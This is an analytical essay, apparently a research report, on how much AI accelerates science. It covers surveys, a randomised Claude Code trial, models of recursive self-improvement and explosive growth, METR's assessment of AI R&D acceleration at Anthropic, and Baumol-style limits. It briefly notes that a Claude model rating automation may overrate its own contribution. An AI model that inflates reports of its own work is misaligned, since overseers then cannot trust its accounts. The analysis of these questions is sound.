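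Checking may also be less thorough than the hours spent on it suggest. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) examined 527 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described a task they had used AI to write code for. Over half described running the code to see whether it worked, but few had written automated tests or asked a colleague to look at it. Code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. Researchers' confidence in their checks was unrelated to the kind of checks they had done. The survey dates from 2025, when researchers had less experience with these tools.

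### From hours to modelled speed-ups

Anthropic's team also estimated how much faster each field could go. They described three scenarios and presented them as the results of assumptions, not as forecasts. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives these figures for research output compared with research without AI:

| Field | Everyone makes full use of today's AI | AI does 75% of the non-physical work | AI does all the non-physical work |
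|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | nearly 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

For the first scenario, the team estimated how many hours AI could take over. They assigned each task one of five levels of AI involvement, based on how well suited the task is to AI, and counted the levels as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the human hours. They estimated that today's AI could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of researchers' hours on a new study.

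They also assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour and that AI can replace an hour of a researcher's work for $6. A study that takes 100 hours then costs $9,500 without AI. If AI takes over 52 of the hours, the study costs 48 × $95 + 52 × $6 = $4,872, so the same budget pays for 1.95 times as many studies. If AI takes over 27 hours, the budget pays for 1.34 times as many. These results are close to the ends of the reported range, from 1.35 times in the arts to 2.02 times in statistics.

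The figure of 15 to 16 times follows from the same prices. If AI does everything, a study costs $6 for every $95 it used to cost, and 95 ÷ 6 is 15.8. The limit therefore depends on the assumed price of AI, not on how intelligent it is, and would double to about 32 times if that price halved. In chemistry, people would still have to do around 40 per cent of the work by hand. For such a field, Jones's earlier formula gives 3.3 times with the same prices and a bottleneck parameter of −1, in line with the report.

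The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. In the first scenario, every researcher uses AI as fully as possible, the AI's work is as good as theirs, and they spend the savings on more research of the same kind. The scenario also counts a study as finished once the researchers have put in their hours, without allowing for reviewers and readers.

In another respect, the scenarios may be too cautious. Anthropic's team used estimates that researchers spend 63 per cent of their time on teaching, reviewing and other duties outside research. If AI took over a tenth of those duties and researchers spent the time saved on research, they would have 17 per cent more time for it, before counting any gain in speed.

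### A randomised trial with social scientists

To find out whether AI causes scientists to produce more, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. A widely cited 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery appeared to have done something similar, but MIT disowned it in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gives the results of a trial by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers. Massenkoff is an economist at Anthropic, and the other two recruited participants from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

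From March 2026, Lyttelton and Wilmers gave two months of free access to Claude Code to 400 researchers who didn't yet use a coding agent. They then surveyed these researchers and a control group over six months. According to the invitation, participants had to work with quantitative data and have an empirical paper from the previous six months. They ranged from third-year doctoral students to full professors.

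The researchers with Claude Code started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

They also used AI somewhat more for individual tasks. For example, 34 per cent used it to clean data, compared with 25 per cent of the control group. For robustness checks, which test whether a result survives a change of method, the figures were 39 and 28 per cent. These differences are small beside a 14 per cent rise in projects. If the extra 11 researchers in every 100 accounted for the whole rise, they must have started more than twice as many projects as usual. More likely, many researchers who already used a chatbot for these tasks switched to Claude Code and worked faster, which would not change these percentages. Some may also have started a project just to try the new tool.

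The trial also shows that comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't can be misleading. Before it began, the same team surveyed 1,260 social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). The 20 per cent who already used coding agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. When the team chose the users at random, the difference in papers disappeared. Most of the gap was therefore probably because early adopters would have posted more papers anyway, although they may also get more out of the tools.

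### What six months can show

Papers in the social sciences often take years. If a typical project takes 18 months from the first analysis to a finished paper, none of the extra projects could have produced a paper by the end of the trial, and any increase would have had to come from work already under way. The lack of extra papers is therefore evidence that Claude Code did little to help people finish old projects, but it is much weaker evidence about the new ones.

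If researchers finish the usual share of the new projects, the number of papers will rise by 14 per cent in a year or two. But if they can write up only a fixed number of papers a year, the extra projects will pile up, like the backlog of hypotheses in Google's survey, and will help only if researchers pick the best ones to finish. A second survey of the same people in 2028 could show which happened.

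A trial of this size could also easily have missed a real rise of 5 or 10 per cent in the number of papers. The first survey included about 1,000 people who didn't use coding agents, which leaves at most 600 or so for the control group. If researchers average one paper every six months, and the number varies between people only by chance, luck alone would produce a gap of more than 13 per cent between the groups about one time in 20.

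Other features of the trial may have made the effect look smaller than it was. Among all the social scientists surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 per cent in March to 40 per cent in October. Some of the control group probably started using them too, which would narrow the difference between the groups. The trial also left out the keenest users, because they had already adopted a coding agent. When Becker and colleagues tried to repeat METR's trial with newer tools, more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the team concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

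Even so, a similar gap between work begun and work finished appears elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from a company that analyses engineers' work to follow 718 companies as their software engineers adopted AI. The engineers became more productive at writing code, but the output of finished software rose by less. With coding agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, made more comments and sent changes back more often. Software takes weeks to finish, while a social science paper takes years, so the time needed to finish work can't fully explain the gap in software.

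The trial measured something close to the speed multiplier, at least for one group of researchers. If the 14 per cent gain carried through to finished work in every field, and a rival's coding agent was six months behind, the work would arrive about 22 days earlier. The trial did not test the better systems still to come, which most of the argument depends on. A two-month loan of a tool from early 2026 is also very different from the full automation in Anthropic's scenarios.

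### More papers on fewer topics

In the OpenAI study, 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But when Anthropic's team surveyed social scientists, 70 per cent were more optimistic about AI's effect on writing publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole, even though the respondents were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

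In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Chicago trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

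Meanwhile, the range of topics narrowed. Hao and colleagues used a computer to map the papers, placing those on similar subjects close together. Papers that used AI covered an area about 5 per cent smaller than the others. The scientists who built on them also engaged less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where it is easiest to use.

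Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain both the threefold difference in papers and the 75 per cent gap among social scientists. The narrowing is harder to explain this way. But most of the papers date from before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset, so AI was most useful in subjects with a lot of data. A language model can also help in subjects with very little. The scientists in Google's survey reported more ideas from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions.

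If research narrowed, AI would bring discoveries forward by less time, because more scientists would work on the same problems and fewer would look for surprises in neglected subjects. Chatbots could narrow research further. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI what to investigate. Thousands of people who ask the same model may get similar suggestions.

### Could AI slow science down?

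The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AI might slow science as a whole. They start from the observation that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by most measures scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the "production-progress paradox".

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the flood of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as the number grows, they stick to the ones that everyone already cites and are more likely to miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which makes a safe project more attractive than one that might take years and fail. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI that speeds up paper writing will make matters worse. They compare it to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth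 is causing the queue.

They also expect more mistakes. Few scientists have learned to test software properly, and reviewers rarely look at the code behind a paper. Even before chatbots, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Each of those papers can waste the time of everyone who builds on it. Another worry is that a model can make good predictions from a wrong theory, which would give scientists less reason to look for a better one.

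The argument depends on why progress slowed. If the remaining problems are harder, the remedy is more research capacity, which AI provides. Kapoor and Narayanan think harder problems explain at most part of the slowdown, because new fields with easy problems keep appearing. They acknowledge that their measures of progress are unreliable. Under one measure, a paper is a breakthrough if later papers cite it without citing its predecessors, and AlphaFold does not qualify.

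Another reply is that Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind the AI of 2025, which was good at producing text and code but made many mistakes. The proofs of autumn 2026 were plainly progress, but the same technology also helped to double the number of submissions to STOC, bringing the flood of papers they feared. In fields with no easy way to check results, the flood could come before any faster progress.

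AI can also look for errors, which Kapoor and Narayanan say would address a real bottleneck. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals. The authors work at Harvard and MIT, and Schwartz was a contractor for Anthropic during the project. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, or 78 per cent. Some may be only rounding errors, and economists will need to work out which ones change an article's conclusions. In another 923 cases the model extended the original analysis, which adds to what economists have to read.

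## Whether the speed-up lasts: harder ideas and AI that improves AI

Even if AI speeds up every field of research, the speed-up may fade. People usually make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. For the speed-up to last, AI would have to keep improving, and how long it does so depends partly on how well AI can do AI research.

### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors (this Jones is the economist Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones):

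**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

Research productivity is the percentage growth each researcher produces in a year. In the industries, products and firms that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of researchers rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The extra researchers kept growth going but did not speed it up.

Computer chips are their best-known example. Under Moore's Law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

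By this measure, ideas are getting harder to find even when β is 1 and each researcher adds the same amount of knowledge every year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark, but the benchmark uses percentages, as economists do when they measure economic growth.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, *r*, are the percentage rise in a field's eventual level of technology from a 1 per cent rise in research input. Over about 40 years, the density of chips doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, so *r* is roughly 5. Although ideas in chip-making have become much harder to find, extra research there still yields unusually large gains.

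In the idea production function, *r* equals 1/β, so strong diminishing returns mean a low *r*. If a field permanently doubles its research input, its level of technology ends up 2^*r* times as high as it would otherwise have been.

| | Returns to research (*r*) | Eventual level after research input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.32 | 1.25 times |
| AI software | about 1 | 2 times |
| Chips | about 5 | 32 times |

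A one-time increase in research input raises productivity permanently but speeds up its growth only for a time. Suppose productivity across the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. With *r* at 0.32, research input must grow by 6.25 per cent a year (2 ÷ 0.32) to sustain that. If AI doubles research input once, productivity growth jumps to 4 per cent, then falls to about 2.7 per cent after 11 years and 2.2 per cent after 30. By then productivity is 22 per cent higher than it would have been without the doubling, and the gap eventually settles at 25 per cent.

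A 25 per cent gain would be very valuable, but it would happen only once, like the light bulb's effect. Research input would have to rise by 12.5 per cent every year to hold growth at 4 per cent. The number of human researchers is unlikely to grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power more than triples each year.

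### When AI does the research on AI

Better software could also increase the number of AI systems doing research without any new chips. Software here means everything that goes into an AI system except the hardware, including its algorithms, training methods and data. If better software lets an AI system do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies do all the research on AI software, research input doubles too, and the copies can look for the next improvement.

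This loop speeds up if *r* is greater than 1, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that AI does all the software research and that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months |
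| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 19 days |

If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of making improvements grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate.

If *r* is above 1, growth is explosive. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, about nine years when *r* is 1.2 and three and a half years when it is 1.9. The model's level of technology becomes infinite at the end of that period, a point economists call a singularity.

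### The explosion condition

AI could also help to design chips, improve other technology and produce ordinary goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put all of these into one model, using an innovation network in which progress in each sector helps research in the others. They find that growth becomes explosive when:

**f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1**

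| Symbol | Automation share in |
|---|---|
| f_S | Research on AI software |
| f_H | Research on computer hardware, mainly chips |
| f_A | Research on all other technology |
| f_Y | Production of ordinary goods and services |

In words, multiply each sector's automation share by its weight, add up the results and see whether they come to more than 1.

If the AI workforce doubles and AI does 10 per cent of chip research, research input in that sector rises by a factor of 2^0.1. With an *r* of 5, chips eventually become 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as good, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Progress in each of the other sectors also enlarges the AI workforce. If the exponents for all the sectors add up to more than 1, the first doubling eventually leads to more than one further doubling.

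Automating other research and ordinary production helps indirectly, by making the economy rich enough to buy more chips. The weight on other research is higher than the *r* of 0.32 because a richer economy also invests in more buildings and machines, which make it richer still. If buildings and machines account for 40 per cent of national income, the weight is 0.32 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.53.

| What AI automates | Total | Result |
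|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of every sector | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| 20% of chip research only | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| All software research only | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| Half of software research and 10% of chip research | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| All other research only | 0.53 | Not explosive |
| All software research and 5% of every other sector | 1.33 | Explosive |

Davidson and colleagues simulated the last case with figures based on recent trends in AI, and their model reached a singularity within six years. Just 5 per cent adds 0.33 to the total, and 0.25 of that comes from chip research.

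### Why chips count for more

In this model, automating 1 per cent of chip research does as much as automating 5 per cent of AI software research, or automating more than 9 per cent of research on other technology. An AI tool that helps only chip designers could therefore do more for later discoveries than a general advance in AI software. Liu and Ma's study of the patent network gives another reason to favour chips, because it found that American semiconductor research was underfunded.

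Better chips take longer to bring results, however, because a new chip may need a new factory, whereas a company can use better software almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software for this reason. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The *r* of 5 also comes from decades in which engineers could keep making components smaller, and physical limits will eventually end that.

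The automation shares make sense only as the share of today's human tasks that machines take over from now on. Engineers have used software to lay out chips for decades, and if that counted towards the 20 per cent, chip research might have passed the threshold long ago without any explosion. The *r* of 5 already includes the help researchers got from those tools, because it compares progress with the number of human researchers.

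### How certain is *r* for software?

Since automating all software research puts the model exactly on the threshold, a small error in *r* could change the result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates *r* at 1.07 and compares this with earlier estimates. The last column of the table shows how much software research AI would have to automate to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition if it automated nothing else.

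| Software studied | Estimate of *r* | Range | Share AI must automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Even 100% is not enough |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Image recognition, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 | 83% and 79% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |

Most of these central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above it. The lower estimates don't rule out an explosion, because with *r* at 0.83, automating all software research and just under 3 per cent of every other sector would be enough to cause one.

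Much of the disagreement is about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly efficiency gains in language models, which range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research input has tripled each year, as they assume, then *r* is 1 if efficiency has also tripled, about 2.1 if it has grown tenfold, and about 0.83 if it has grown 2.5-fold, which is one estimate for the largest models. AI companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model.

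Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Limits of computing power and data

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. In 2024 about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the number of experiments they could run, so they would produce more ideas than they could test, much as in Jones's model.

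How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are enough. Researchers often try an idea on a small model first because a full-size test costs so much. If results from small models predict what will happen in large ones, a fixed stock of chips can test a lot of ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that better software alone cannot cause an explosion if each test has to grow along with the largest models. It is not yet clear whether tests have to grow in this way.

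Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be of any use. There is evidence that recent ones have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

**capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T**

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Suppose *T* stays at 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that no existing computer was large enough to exploit.

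Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different improvements. Past data cannot show how successful that search would be.

More chips would ease all these limits, and revenue from AI helps to pay for them. But chips need data centres and power stations, which an AI system can't build quickly, even if it can quickly find a more efficient algorithm. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

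Training data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in biology.

### The tasks that people keep

Davidson and colleagues' condition also assumes that fast tasks can largely make up for slow ones. It combines human and machine research as a geometric mean, which corresponds to a bottleneck parameter (θ) of 0. With Jones's value of −1, tasks that only people can do would eventually limit the pace of research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive in that case if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

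Tadepalli works out how fast is fast enough, with the numbers of chips and human researchers held constant. AI software has to improve in two ways at once:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, the work that only people can do limits progress, however many AI researchers there are.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does with each unit of computing power. If it rises too slowly, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same chips across all of them.

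Tadepalli estimates AI capability using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of the work, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. Better software accounts for only about 46 per cent of the growth in the time horizon, and the rest comes from more computing power, so with a fixed number of chips each doubling would take more than nine months.

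Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. With θ at −1, the capability figure falls to about 2.7, still well above 1. On these figures, AI is learning new research tasks quickly enough, and the greater risk to the feedback is that a fixed number of chips could run too few AI researchers.

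Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations that varied every input within the range of published estimates. Growth became explosive in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this share isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. The capability estimate assumes that how long a task takes a person shows how hard it is for AI, but choosing a promising question might take a person a few minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming.

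If AI improves only some parts of its own design, progress may speed up only briefly, until the other parts become the bottleneck.

### How fast the loop can turn

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that most of these models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI researchers must finish designing and training a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

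Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Suppose no cycle can take less than three months. After four years there have been five doublings, so computers are only 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity but still allows extremely rapid progress.

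Such a floor is realistic, since Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving a finished model with further training. Ord thinks growth will probably speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a faster steady rate and finally level off near some limit, which could come from the chips, the algorithms or the training data. The singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is therefore best read as a date by which their model must have stopped matching reality.

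### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues compare the strength of today's feedback with the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points. When *r* is 1, progress sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise also doubles research output, so each point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

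Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the 16 points produced all of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point raised productivity by about 4 per cent.

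The comparison depends heavily on *r*, though. The threshold drops to about 8 per cent with the estimate of 1.89 for language models, so 9 per cent would be enough, but it rises to 19 per cent with the estimate from chess programs. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to, so the feedback may now be closer to the threshold than the average is.

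Self-reported gains are also weak evidence. In a report on its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) explains that people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up probably exceed the increase in the value they produce, because AI encourages them to do extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take may feel ten times as fast, even if the project needed only one.

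Counting lines of code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this plausibly means each researcher is more than twice as productive, but that research as a whole has sped up less because it also needs computing power. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

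By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else went faster, the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise in code must then mean either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the new code is worth little. METR (2026) lists possible reasons for the code's low value, such as AI writing longer programs to do the same job, or researchers producing code that contributes nothing because they enjoy making it.

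### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether its models were improving faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

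The main estimate, from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

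Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of work achieves what used to take almost two. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra progress, each year at this pace brings Anthropic's next models forward by eight or nine months. This directly supports the premise that advances in AI bring forward more capable AI researchers.

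A doubled pace does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. A one-time increase in research input from AI could also have doubled Anthropic's pace, and that gain would fade as improvements got harder. A pace that kept rising without more staff or chips would be a better sign of explosive growth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

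Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also found much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put its central estimate only just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed that mark. The uncertainty was too large to tell a figure just below 2 from one just above it, so the public statement sounded more definite than the private report.

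### How much of the research AI does

Davidson and colleagues' condition depends on the automation share. Anthropic has tried to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised.

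The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of it.

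If 26 per cent were the automation share for all AI software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the explosion condition. AI would then have to automate about 11 per cent of every other sector, or about 15 per cent of chip research alone, to reach the threshold. But one company's figure is weak evidence about the others, and the index doesn't quite measure the automation share used in the model. It counts a task that Claude leads as Claude's, even though people spend time supervising it, and leaves out the help Claude gives with other tasks.

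The index also weights each category by the staff time spent on it. When Claude takes over a task, staff spend less time on it, so the task counts for less. This could make automation look lower than it would with fixed weights. Claude may also overrate its own contribution, which would make automation look higher. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is better evidence than the 26 per cent figure alone, since most of these faults would have affected both measurements.

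### Progress that stays inside AI research

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up its own improvement, so AI research could accelerate while medicine and materials science see little benefit.

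They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest where a computer can score its work, as in programming, mathematics and much of AI research. METR also found the doubled pace on well-specified tasks, so it may be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at messier work, such as interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

If the speed-up stayed limited to a few fields, an AI advance would mainly lead to earlier advances in AI, along with some in mathematics and software, and there would be little reason to give it extra credit for discoveries in other fields.

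AI progress in one narrow area could still help other fields. Current AI systems do less well where data are scarce, partly because they need huge amounts of training data. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might find one that learns from a few examples. Biologists would benefit from that algorithm at least as much as programmers, because each biological example can take weeks of laboratory work.

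## From discovery to use

A company can start using a better algorithm within days, but most discoveries take much longer to help anyone. Doctors have to learn about a new drug, and builders have to learn to work with a new material. How much people gain from faster research therefore depends on the rest of the economy, large parts of which change slowly.

### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. In one, which includes most manufacturing, workers produce more per hour every year. In the other, output per hour barely changes, often because customers are paying for the labour itself. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and audiences don't want it played faster.

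Wages in the two sectors rise together, because musicians would otherwise leave for better-paid work. If wages and factory productivity both rise by 2 per cent a year, the cost of making an air conditioner stays the same, but the cost of the concert rises by 2 per cent a year and doubles in 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

If people keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, more and more workers have to move into the slow sector. The table uses Baumol's formulas for an economy where the workers start evenly split between the two sectors and factory output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year.

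| Years from the start | Factory output per hour | Workers in the slow sector | Total output | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.46 times | 0.5% |
| 100 | 7.4 times | 88% | 1.76 times | 0.2% |
| 200 | 55 times | 98% | 1.96 times | 0.04% |
| No limit | No limit | 100% | 2 times | 0 |

Total output can at most double, however productive the factories become. Once the factories need almost no workers, nearly everyone is a musician, but that is only twice as many musicians as at the start.

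Nobody in this economy gets poorer, though. After 100 years people have 76 per cent more of both goods and concerts. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that living standards can rise a lot even when overall growth is slow, and that the important question is how much AI will improve each sector. New products can also substitute for what a slow sector produces. Baumol himself noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, and an AI tutor might do the same for some kinds of teaching.

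### Weak links in the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When machines take over producing something, it becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up with very few tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because those tasks are essential and expensive. Growth stays steady instead of exploding. It is limited, in their words, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

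Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive in one part of the economy and nothing else changed:

**new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(−1/θ)**

Here *s* is that part's share of national income, and θ is now the bottleneck parameter for the whole economy, not just for research.

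| What becomes infinitely productive | Gain if θ is −2.3 | Gain if θ is −1 | Gain if θ is −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All work done at a computer (a third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half the economy | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use a θ of −2.3 for most of their results. At that value, perfecting a third of the economy would raise total output by about 19 per cent. The formula leaves out the workers the machines replace. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 per cent.

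Computers are a precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened, even with the same improvements in existing machines. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's conclusion about research, that automating more tasks matters more than perfecting the ones machines already do. However, the evidence is fragile because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks people had automated and when. If the true pace of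 automation was half their estimate, machines may have improved at their tasks hardly any faster than people did.

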